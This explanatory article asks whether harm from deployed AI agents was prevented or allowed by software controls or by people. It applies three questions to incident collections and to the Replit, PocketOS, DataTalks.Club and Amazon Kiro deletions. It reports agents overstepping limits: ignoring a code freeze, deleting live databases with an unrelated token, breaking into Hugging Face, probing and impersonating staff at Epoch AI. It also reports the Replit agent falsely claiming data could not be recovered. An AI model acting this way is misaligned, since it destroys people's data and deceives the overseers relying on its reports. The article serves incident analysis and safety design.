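# Where the safety of deployed AI agents depends on people rather than software controls

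## What stands between an AI agent's mistake and real harm?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or machinery over several steps, with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions with text, an agent can edit a file, send a payment or steer a driverless taxi. Most office agents consist of a large language model, the same kind of AI that powers chatbots, and a surrounding layer of ordinary software called the harness. The harness passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results to the model.

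Many of the mistakes AI agents make harm nobody, because software or a person prevents the harm. Software may deny the agent the permission it would need to do damage, or an engineer may restore the previous night's backup. Most companies that run agents rely on both kinds of protection.

### How an agent acts

Suppose a developer types "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. (Tests are small programs that check whether the main program works.) The developer has specified the goal but none of the steps. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the steps the agent might take: it runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again.

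The agent runs in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, a similar product from OpenAI. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular command. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the text so far and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a final message. Any plan is part of the same growing text, and the model can revise it after each result. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the user gets control back only at the end unless they interrupt.

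An agent's tools determine what it can do. How much it does without asking depends on how people configure the system, according to *How are AI agents used?* (2026). Claude Code, running in a developer's terminal, can use any command the developer could type there. If the developer's machine stores the password to the company's live customer database, the agent can probably use that password too.

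An agent can do serious damage during an ordinary task, even when nobody attacks it. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt a reported database deletion offline, as a software project with a bug to fix. The project's tests used the same database as the live website, and the test set-up recreated one of its tables from scratch. An agent that ran the tests to check its fix wiped 1,206 live records. Current models did this in about half of the sessions. In a matched version, where the tests used a temporary database, all 15 sessions left the records alone. Running the tests is both the first and the last step on Anthropic's list, and any competent programmer would have done it. The project's documentation mentioned the shared database, but readers had to work out for themselves that running the tests would delete live records.

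### Software controls and human measures

A software control is a technical measure that blocks, limits or undoes an action regardless of what anyone decides at the time. In the example, a database password that allows reading but not deleting would have saved the records, as would a sandbox, a computing environment with no connection to the live system. A human measure is a protection that works only if a person acts, for example if a developer reads the agent's request and refuses it, or if an engineer responds to an alarm.

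Computer security has long drawn a similar line. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *technical controls* as safeguards that the system itself carries out through hardware, software or firmware, and *operational controls* as those that mainly people carry out. NIST's main catalogue of controls no longer uses these categories because it is not always clear where a given control belongs. For example, a person chose the read-only password, and software makes most backups. The distinction used here is whether someone has to act when the control is needed. Once the password is in place, it works without anyone doing anything, whereas a backup doesn't bring back any data until somebody restores it, unless restoring is also automatic.

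A change of setting can switch the same product between a human measure and a software control. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks the user before it edits a file or runs a shell command, so the protection is a human measure. In auto mode, a program called a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it classifies as risky, without asking anyone. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, so a developer who never changes the setting has swapped a human measure for a software control, perhaps without noticing.

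Written instructions to the agent fit neither definition. "Make no changes without permission" is a request to the model, and nothing enforces it. When a session grows too long, the harness also condenses it into a summary, and Anthropic warns that this may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Wang and colleagues list a case in which summarization removed a personal assistant's instruction to only suggest deletions, and the assistant then deleted more than 200 emails.

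### Where people come in

People can affect the outcome at four stages: when they set up the agent's access before a run, when they approve or watch its work, when they respond to alerts, and when they repair the damage afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, covers all four. It recommends points of human control throughout an agent's work, from approval and live interruption to audit and reversal. The agencies address developers, vendors and operators, and largely leave each organisation to decide which employee does what. The division of labour below is usual in a sizeable software company, though in a start-up one developer may do all of it.

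Before an agent runs, people decide which tools and passwords it gets and which of its actions will need a person's approval. Security or platform engineers tend to set the company-wide rules, the team that owns a database controls access to it, and the developer who uses the agent chooses the rest. The agencies advise giving an agent the least access that its task requires. They also want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when a human must approve an action. Much of what later counts as a software control, such as a read-only password, is set up by engineers at this stage.

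During the run, the job passes to an overseer, meaning anyone whose work includes approving, watching, advising or stopping an agent. With coding agents, the overseer is usually just the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, but that nearly all of it now falls on users, who are also trying to finish their own task. In the example, the agent would ask to run a command called "make test". Developers run commands like that all day, and only an overseer who already knew that the tests shared the live database would have had a reason to refuse.

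If nobody refuses, the next chance to prevent harm comes when something looks wrong: a monitoring program detects vanishing records, or a customer complains. The alert goes to a responder, who has to work out whether it is real and whether to stop the agent or cancel its passwords. In most software companies the responder is an engineer on call, and larger ones also have a security team that watches around the clock. One coding agent deleted a company's production database in nine seconds, faster than anyone on call could read an alert and act on it. A late response can still limit the damage, because an agent may go on to compound its first error. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about AI systems that respond to outages, made this point in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). Responders also can't act if no alert reaches them. In one case from the same article,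 an Anthropic model got into another organisation's live systems and nobody noticed for months.

In the last stage, recovery, database administrators or infrastructure engineers restore the data, while managers and support staff deal with the customers. How much they can restore depends on where the agent acted. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can reverse a bad edit with a couple of keystrokes. This undo doesn't cover databases, outside services or deployments (releases of new software to the live site). For those, somebody must have arranged a backup beforehand, and the people who set up the agent's access must have kept that backup out of its reach.

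### Incidents and near-misses

An incident is an event in which an agent caused harm or broke a boundary that the people in charge had set. A near-miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, thanks to a control, a person or luck. For example, it is a near-miss if an agent runs the dangerous tests and deletes nothing only because its password doesn't give it permission to delete.

Definitions of an incident differ in how close to harm an event has to come, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm for an "AI incident" and uses "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes both definitions and builds on them. In workplace safety, by contrast, the international standard ISO 45001 treats a near miss as a type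 of incident in which no injury or ill health occurs, according to OSHwiki.

The totals depend heavily on the definition used. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records and separated actual harm from harm that researchers had only shown to be possible. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. This percentage is not a failure rate, as Kumar and colleagues warn, because security researchers publish many demonstrations and nobody knows how many agent runs went well.

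Wang and colleagues found 72 incidents that did real-world harm, 62 of which involved no attacker. The two most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, and taking a high-impact action without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would have required, which they call unchecked authority. Language models assigned these labels, and another model chose the same cause in only 55 of the 72 cases, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. The finding that most incidents involved no attacker is better supported, because the models agreed on whether there was one in 66 cases.

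Public reports can also be wrong about who was at fault. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and found human error. Only 2 of 253 records were contradicted outright like this, but another 76 needed some correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model.

Near-misses hardly appear in the public record. Kumar and colleagues have 92 records of failures without an attacker, and 87 of them ended in real harm. The true share is probably lower, because a company whose read-only password stopped a deletion has no reason to tell anyone and may not even know it happened. Aviation has formal systems for collecting near-misses as well as accidents. For agents, most cases in which a protection worked are missing from the record, which makes any protection look less effective than it is.

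### Layers of protection

Safety specialists often picture protections as slices of Swiss cheese, an image from the psychologist James Reason. Each slice is a barrier between a hazard and the people it could hurt, and its holes are weaknesses. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes these holes as opening and closing at random. Harm occurs when they all happen to line up. In computer security, the same idea is called defence in depth, and the six cyber agencies recommend it for agents. It means using several overlapping controls so that no single failure is enough to cause harm.

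The Swiss cheese model fits agents, with two reservations. First, some holes never close. The sandbox in Codex, for example, covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. An agent that reaches a database through an outside tool therefore bypasses the sandbox every time. Second, holes in different layers can have the same cause. If one careless decision gives the agent a password that opens both the live database and its backups, both layers fail together. This matters a good deal to industries that estimate risk by multiplying the failure probabilities of each layer, because that calculation assumes the layers fail independently.

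An outcome can depend on software or on a person. In the example, the live records could have survived because the tests had their own database, because the password did not allow deletion, because the developer knew what the command would do and refused it, or because somebody restored a backup. In the first two cases software saved the records, and the developer's attention made no difference that day. In the last two a person did, and a safety claim that listed only the sandbox and the permissions would omit what worked. Similarly, explaining a loss means identifying which layer would have prevented it had it held. Published accounts often do not give enough detail to tell. Kumar and colleagues tried to record how the safeguards had performed in each case, but left this out of their statistics because the sources covered it too poorly.

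## How can one tell whether an outcome hinged on people or on software?

Either software or a person could have saved the live records that an agent wiped by running a project's tests. Most losses are like this. Anyone looking back can list technical and human measures that would have prevented the harm, and then blame whichever was missing and suits them. Three questions make the choice less arbitrary:

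1. Would a feasible software control have stopped the harm, whatever people did at the time?
2. Would a different human action have changed the outcome, at a stage one can name and on the information that the person then had?
3. Was the time available longer than the time a person needed?

A control is feasible if it existed at the time, the organisation could have afforded it, and the agent could still have done its job. Without the last condition, the answer to the first question would always be yes, because switching an agent off prevents all the harm it could do. The second question requires a named stage, such as approval or response, because nobody can check a claim like "someone should have noticed". A person has to notice the first visible sign, work out what it means and act before the harm becomes final. The answer can differ between stages. A deletion may happen too fast for anyone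 to stop it, but a database administrator may still have days to restore the backup.

An outcome was software-decided if a feasible software control would have prevented the harm and no person could have done so in time. It was people-decided if no feasible control would have worked but a person could have prevented the harm in time. It was joint if either would have been enough, or if preventing the harm took both, such as an alert that nobody had installed and a responder to act on it. Occasionally nothing available at the time would have helped, and the case falls outside all three groups. Far more often, the published account has too little detail to establish whether a control or a person could have prevented the harm, and the result is unknown.

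For a near-miss, the questions run in reverse: if the protection that worked had been absent, would anything else have prevented the harm?

### An invented example

Suppose an online tool shop has an agent that updates its prices every night. One night, a supplier that has always listed prices in cents switches to dollars, but the agent still divides by 100. At 2:00 it lists a $40 drill for 40 cents and cuts the prices of 3,000 other products by a similar proportion. At 2:30 a monitoring program sends the employee on call the message "Average price down 99%." The warehouse ships the night's orders at 6:00, and after that the shop cannot get the goods back.

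A simple rule that rejects overnight price changes of more than 50% would have stopped this, so the answer to the first question is yes. The employee could also have taken the shop offline and cancelled the orders. The message gave them reason to, and they had three and a half hours for a job that might take one. The outcome therefore depended on both the software and the employee.

Small changes to the story change the result. If the shop sold software licences, which buyers receive by email seconds after paying, the first customers would have received them before the alert went out. The employee could have limited the loss, but those first sales would be software-decided. If the shop regularly held surprise penny sales across its whole range, a limit on price changes would have blocked those promotions too. The outcome would then have depended on the employee, making it people-decided.

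Staffing complicates the third question. If the employee on call was ill and nobody was covering, the people on duty had no chance of reacting by 6:00, although a normally staffed team would have had plenty of time. The question is therefore worth asking twice, once about the staff who were there and once about the staff the company could reasonably have had. If only the second answer is yes, the manager who drew up the rota could still have changed the outcome.

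### Is everything human error?

The main objection to this test is that a missing control is itself somebody's decision. An engineer connected the agent to the shop's prices without adding a limit, and a manager may have knowingly approved this. If every outcome decided by software traces back to a human choice, then everything is human error and the three categories become one.

The premise is true, but the objection confuses what kind of protection would have worked with whose decision it was. The decision is always a person's, so it is more useful to ask whether that person was designing the system or operating it. Designers choose the permissions, the alerts, the backups and the size of the team on call. Operators approve, watch, respond and restore while the system is running. A designer usually has days to think, can test the result, and makes one decision that covers every later run,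 whereas an operator may have minutes and decides one case. The remedies differ too. Adding a price limit protects the shop every night from then on, but telling the employee to be more careful protects it only as long as they remember.

Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP, is a well-developed version of this idea from safety engineering. It treats safety as control at several levels, where regulators constrain companies, managers constrain operations, and operators constrain the machinery. Information about what is happening flows back up. Accidents occur when a constraint is missing or unenforced, or when the information is missing, wrong or late. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to AI. Under STAMP, the shop's missing price limit and an employee who ignores the alert are failures at different levels, and calling both "human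 error" hides the difference.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view about agents from 695 reported incidents. It argues that the same model doing the same task can fail in different ways, depending on how much it completes before a person is next involved and whether anyone can undo the result. Both are properties of the deployment, so part of the responsibility lies with whoever configured it.

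In small companies, the same person may both design and operate a system. A developer who leaves a powerful password on a laptop and later approves a bad command has done both. The test can still separate the two decisions because it depends on when each was made and what it controlled, not on the developer's job title.

### Hindsight and blame

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. It mostly distorts the answer to the second question. "Average price down 99%" is hard to misread. But suppose the employee had instead received the message "Unusual order volume", and had received the same message on twenty harmless nights that month. Going back to sleep would then have been a reasonable decision, even though it cost the shop a lot of money. To judge that decision fairly, an investigator has to reconstruct what was on the employee's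 screen, including all the false alarms.

A judgment can also be too forgiving. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, recalls the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Vaughan found that technical problems became acceptable through repeated judgments that the risk was manageable, and each decision to go ahead could become a reason for the next. "The information then available" therefore includes earlier warnings. Twenty false alarms in a month may excuse the employee, but the shop's manager should have concluded from them that the alert was useless. Singh wants the same scrutiny of how OpenAI staff interpreted warnings and on what grounds they continued the evaluations during which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

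Companies have an interest in whether people or software get the blame. Popchanovska and colleagues draw on Timothy Coombs's theory of crisis communication, in which organisations under pressure can deny responsibility, play it down, or apologise and compensate. Denial includes scapegoating, and after an agent incident a company can blame the customer or the model. A company that sells an agent benefits if the customer seems to be at fault, and Amazon attributed an outage involving its coding agent Kiro to "user error". A company that runs its own agents benefits if the model seems to have acted alone. Singh objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it treats the agents' autonomy as the cause and hides the company's responsibility for the conditions they worked in. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, also dislikes the phrase, as a humanising metaphor that makes good headlines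 and obscures the issues.

The model may still be at fault, but a harmful act alone does not establish why the model did it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that when researchers have looked more closely at worrying model behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. A claim that the model "decided" to do something therefore needs as much evidence as a claim of user error.

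### What the incident collections record

Several large collections of AI incidents are now public. The Agent Incident Registry seems the best place to look up how many incidents were due to people, because it has a label for causal role. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and merged duplicates, which reduced 602 candidates to 487 records. Each record has a source they could open and a supporting quotation. They gave each record one of four labels.

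| Causal role | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| The AI system was the target | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| A person acted on the AI's output | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Someone only drew out a response | 2 | 0 |

Leaving out machines that do not use generative AI reduces the first row to the 336 records mentioned earlier, 81 of them with actual harm. One curator assigned or settled all the labels. A second person checked every record but could see the existing labels, so there is no measure of how often two people labeling independently would agree. Kumar and colleagues marked 113 of the causal labels as debatable, and different ways of resolving them would put the 33% in the first row anywhere from 27% to 42%.

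A bigger problem is that the labels don't show whether an outcome hinged on people or on software. "The agent acted" means that the system took the consequential step without a human choice in between. It doesn't show whether a permission limit or an alert responder would have prevented the harm, so the 81 cases could be any mix of outcomes decided by software, by people or by both. The 36 records in the third row concern people who relied on what an AI system told them, not people who were overseeing an agent. None of the fields that Kumar and colleagues describe cover staffing, training or response times, and for 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't include information on how the software controls performed.

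The registry offers only weak evidence that human approval prevents harm. Among the 336 records, 54% of those with fully autonomous agents involved actual harm, compared with 8% of those in which the agent needed a person's approval. But only 25 records involve approval, and 23 of them are researchers' demonstrations or reports of a weakness, which almost never involve actual harm. More than half of the records with fully autonomous agents describe attacks or failures in real use. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted for the type of record, using the full catalogue, the figures became 45% and 41%. The adjusted figure for approval depends on very few real-world cases, and they draw no conclusion about autonomy from either comparison.

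Wang, Zhu and colleagues come closer to answering the second and third questions. They searched 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents for cases involving agents, checked the candidates against news reports, and arrived at 695 incidents. They define agents broadly enough to include chatbots. In 242 of the incidents, the system took the lead and people mainly delegated, approved or observed. The researchers derived 12 types of failure from the cases, and an incident can belong to more than one. Two of the researchers separately coded 139 incidents, with good agreement.

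Four of the types describe what happened once something had gone wrong:

| Type of failure | All 695 incidents | The 242 in which the system took the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had further effects | 152 | 38 |
| The error was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it in time | 60 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the system or hand over to a person, and it didn't work | 42 | 17 |
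| The people affected could not undo or remedy the harm | 42 | 20 |

The second row, which covers 22% of the incidents in which the system took the lead, comes closest to counting the cases that fail the third question, at least for stopping an action before it takes effect. That is some reason to doubt plans that rely on a person stepping in. Still, the outcome may have depended on people even when nobody had time to stop the action, because somebody might have restored the data afterwards. The third row is harder to classify. At an Australian telecommunications company, an agent kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. The staff had noticed and acted, but they lacked a working stop control.

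Wang, Zhu and colleagues use the counts only to describe what has been reported, and draw no conclusions from differences between them. They wanted to code finer details, such as whether the agent needed approval, but incident reports rarely recorded them consistently enough. In a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that over 200 relevant cases are missing in total.

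Popchanovska and colleagues studied what happened after incidents. They gathered 9,705 entries from three databases, each represented by one news article, and used a language model to extract the reported responses and classify 6,893 of the entries. MIT's existing list of ways to reduce AI risk did not cover every response they found, so they added four categories, which include "Avoidance & Denial" as well as lawsuits, financial measures and restrictions on products. At least one of these new kinds of response appears in 77% to 81% of the classified entries, depending on the database, but that range does not show that most companies deny responsibility. The study is useful here mainly as a warning about sources. It records what news articles reported, including promises that may not have been kept, and a company's public explanation of a failure may itself be defensive.

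### Why the counts give no share for people

No one can calculate from these collections what share of agent incidents people caused, and better labels alone would not make it possible.

In a joint case, either a software control or a person would have prevented the harm. The case counts fully towards both, so their shares can add up to far more than 100%. The record is also misleading because it omits near-misses. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions in a year. Software blocks 900 of them, people catch 95 of the rest, and five do harm. A perfect record of those five would show software and people failing every time, but would leave out the 900 actions that software blocked and the 95 that people caught.

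Collections of real incidents are also far from a perfect record of harms, because they depend on who publishes. The largest group of records in the Agent Incident Registry comes from a single researcher's website. Of the registry's 336 records, 24% involve actual harm, but that share rises to 31% without the website's records and to 40% without those from the ten largest sources. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in what the registry contains. The public also sees only a small part of what happens inside AI companies. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites a September 2026 Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models.

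Public facts about staffing are especially scarce and tend to come from companies that chose to disclose them. In October 2026, agents that the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs was testing looked for answers on the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, they probed the site for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but accessed no private data. In its own account, Trajectory Labs mentions a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, points out that no regulator had required either organisation to publish anything. If they had not chosen to publish, an outsider applying the test would probably have looked only at the software.

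### METR's call for root-cause investigations

We could learn more from a single case that outsiders investigate thoroughly than from a large collection of cases with little detail. On July 28, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, described how such investigations could work. It wants AI companies to log incidents in which agents act against human intent, and to let outside investigators lead the investigations of the most serious ones, or at least review them in depth.

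The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises what METR thinks investigators should establish. They should first find out which models took part and under what conditions, which safeguards were active, and how the agent's reasoning developed. They should also check whether the agent deceived people, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They should then determine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with its source. To do this, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to get basic facts out sooner.

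Such an investigation would help considerably to answer the first of the three questions, because investigators who can reproduce the behaviour can add a control and see whether it works. METR's list is less useful for the other two because it focuses on why the model behaved as it did. Interviews with staff would help, as would the activity logs that Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to draw on. The logs would show what the agent did and when, but somebody would also have to establish when each alert went out, who was on duty, what they could see and when they acted.

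METR's first large investigation of this kind, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), examined the Hugging Face case under an agreed scope that excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and its planned fixes. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total, according to METR's scope statement, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. Singh argues that outside evaluators need a remit that covers the company's decisions, as well as enough time to verify what they find. Singh would also require the company to write down its evidence and reasons whenever it restarts an evaluation after a failure. Staff would write this record before anyone knew how the restart would turn out, so hindsight would not influence it.

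## Who could have prevented the deletions of production data by coding agents?

Four episodes between July 2025 and April 2026 are publicly documented in enough detail to apply the three questions. In three of them, a coding agent deleted production data, meaning the data that a live service runs on. In the fourth, at Amazon, an agent deleted part of a running system and customers lost a service for hours, though nobody has reported lost data. Most of the evidence comes from people who suffered the damage and companies that sold the tools, so the source of each claim matters.

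*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found data loss in 31% of 547 reported failures of coding agents.

### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. In July 2025 he was making an app for it without a developer, using Replit, a platform where an agent writes and runs programs that customers describe in ordinary language. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it kept making changes. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that wiped the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies, according to SaaStr's account.

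At the time, Replit apps used one database for both testing and real customers, so the agent had access to live data throughout development. Nobody at SaaStr had chosen to give it that access, and it had never occurred to them that the testing and live databases would be the same. Lemkin also could not enforce the code freeze, because the platform had no setting for one and his warnings were only text.

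The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version. This was false, and he recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin told the magazine that knowing what he learned afterwards would not have prevented the deletion, but he would have challenged the agent's claim about recovery.

The answers to the three questions largely agree that the deletion was software-decided. Software companies commonly kept separate databases for testing and live use, and Replit announced them for its customers within days of the deletion, so this control was feasible and would have prevented it. Lemkin had already forbidden the deletion, the agent did not ask him first, and he did not know that the live data was exposed. Recovering the data did depend on a person, but the agent had just given Lemkin a reason not to try.

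Wang and colleagues rebuilt this case and many others offline and tested whether several kinds of added text reduced harm. Restating a rule didn't prevent most of the harm. A warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, for instance that the tests would drop the production database, reduced harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Harm stayed between 83% and 98% with a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard. Lemkin's eleven warnings were less effective because they didn't name the hazard, but he could not have named one he didn't know about.

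### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday, April 24, 2026, its coding agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The date comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. Some coverage implies April 25, the day he published it.

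The agent ran into a login problem. It then found an access token, which works like a password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses at Railway, the company that hosted its systems. The agent used it to send Railway a single command to delete a volume, a virtual disk that held both the production database and its backups. Railway's system did not prompt for confirmation, and nine seconds later everything on the volume was gone.

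Crane's team had made the token and left it in the file, without knowing that it could delete anything. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all, but *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, lists narrower tokens that a customer could have chosen. Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the token too much power. The narrower tokens might not have helped much, because they limit a program to one workspace, project or environment, whereas Crane wanted limits on the type of action. A token made for managing web addresses in production could presumably still have deleted the production volume.

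Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and renters were arriving at counters where staff had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. On Sunday, Railway restored the data from a separate offsite disaster backup. The 30 hours reported in headlines is how long Crane had waited when he wrote his post, and recovering all his data took longer.

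Crane and Cooper both told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Customers had waited about two days for it. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion also made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, which may partly account for the delay. The staff who first handled the case may also not have known about the offsite copies, or not thought of them.

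An exchange from eleven days earlier suggests the same. On April 13, another Railway customer reported deleting the wrong volume with the same command and asked whether Railway had a copy. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. The employee said the 48-hour period for undoing a deletion applied only to deletions made on Railway's website, not to those made by programs. The reply did not mention offsite backups.

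The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene, so preventing it depended on a software control. Railway already had a 48-hour delay on deletions made through its website, but the delay did not cover commands from programs. Extending it to those commands would have prevented the loss, and Railway did so within days. Railway's designers had less excuse than Crane did, because their own support desk had described the gap on April 13.

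People could still have limited the loss before and after the deletion. Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so PocketOS could have known that it needed a copy elsewhere. Afterwards, the length of the outage depended on how quickly the question of whether the data could be recovered reached someone at Railway who could answer it.

### The course platform and the forgotten file

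Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that offers free data engineering courses. On the evening of February 26, 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a new project's website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. He used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers, databases and networks to match a written description. Terraform keeps a record of what it has built, called a state file, and the command "terraform destroy" deletes everything listed there.

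Grigorev (2026) writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that the agent advised him to keep his new project separate from the existing course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. In an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he had also turned off the agent's permission requests. He had forgotten that Terraform's state file was still on his old computer, and without it Terraform started building everything a second time. Grigorev noticed that it was creating about a hundred items instead of the five or six he expected, and stopped the agent.

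He then told it to delete only the duplicates, to leave production alone and to show him a list first. While it was working, he copied the old state file across and pointed the agent to it. Without his noticing, the agent unpacked the file into its working folder, so Terraform's record now listed the live course platform. The agent then suggested "terraform destroy" as a simpler way to finish the clean-up, and Grigorev thought this sensible and let it run. At about 11 p.m. he found that the database, the servers and the network were gone, along with two and a half years of students' work.

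He wasn't worried at first, because AWS made a backup every night. He had not known that deleting the database would delete those backups too. To get technical help, he had to buy a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS replied within 40 minutes and found a copy that he could not see from his account. Restoring the database, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table, took a full day.

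Grigorev and the agent both contributed to this outcome. AWS and Terraform both offered settings that protect a database from deletion, and Grigorev had not switched them on. He is also the only person in the four cases who is known to have been aware of the harmful command before it ran. How long he had to object is unclear, because in the interview he says the agent asked him, but in his written account it announced what it would do and he didn't stop it. Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for confirmation. Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, an option that skips the wait. If he had read such a list, he would probably have noticed his production database on it.

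Letting the agent go ahead was reasonable given what Grigorev believed at that moment. But the missing state file and the hundred unexpected items had already shown him that evening that he was wrong about what Terraform had on record. He blames himself for the incident, not the agent, and says that working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production file into that folder and then run the command.

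### Amazon's "user error"

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, went down for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. The Financial Times revealed the outage in February 2026 in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and that it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment. Employees said that such tools got the same permissions as the engineers who used them. Changes like these normally required a second person's approval, but in this case the engineers did not need it.

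Amazon called this "user error, not AI error". It said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon repeated the argument in a public reply the next day, blaming a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions).

Amazon's own details point to an earlier design fault, not to a mistake by the engineer on the day, as "user error" suggests. Someone had misconfigured a role, which allowed any destructive command that followed. Whoever set up the role, or failed to check it, had at least as much to do with the outage as the engineer who was using Kiro.

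Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. Railway's customer made that sort of mistake in April, apparently without an agent. But the agent may still have mattered, because the engineers had let it choose the method. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the outages "entirely foreseeable". Amazon also had reasons to prefer an explanation that cleared Kiro, because it sells the tool and had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week.

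The newspaper and Amazon also disagree about how many incidents there were. The newspaper reported a second disruption involving an AI tool, and quoted Amazon as saying that "both instances" were user error. In its public reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true, because Amazon had also told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

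A role with narrower permissions would have prevented the December outage. A second engineer might also have prevented it, if they had understood what Kiro was about to do. The outage therefore probably depended on both permissions and people, but nobody has said whether the engineer using Kiro saw its plan, or how long the plan was visible before Kiro carried it out. This leaves the third question unanswered.

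### Which fixes did they choose?

| Who | Software controls | Human measures |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Separate databases for testing and live use; easier rollback; a mode in which the agent can only plan; access for the agent to Replit's documentation | A postmortem |
| Railway | A 48-hour delay before deletions by programs take effect, and a delay before backups disappear | None announced |
| Grigorev | Protection against deletion; a state file stored online; backups outside Terraform; an automatic restore test every night | Reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself |
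| AWS | "Numerous safeguards", mostly unnamed | Peer review for production access; staff training |

The companies' fixes don't match their explanations very well. Amazon blamed access settings, but the only fixes it has named rely on people. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI", but Railway changed its own software. A company's changes are probably better evidence than its press statements of what it thinks would have prevented the harm.

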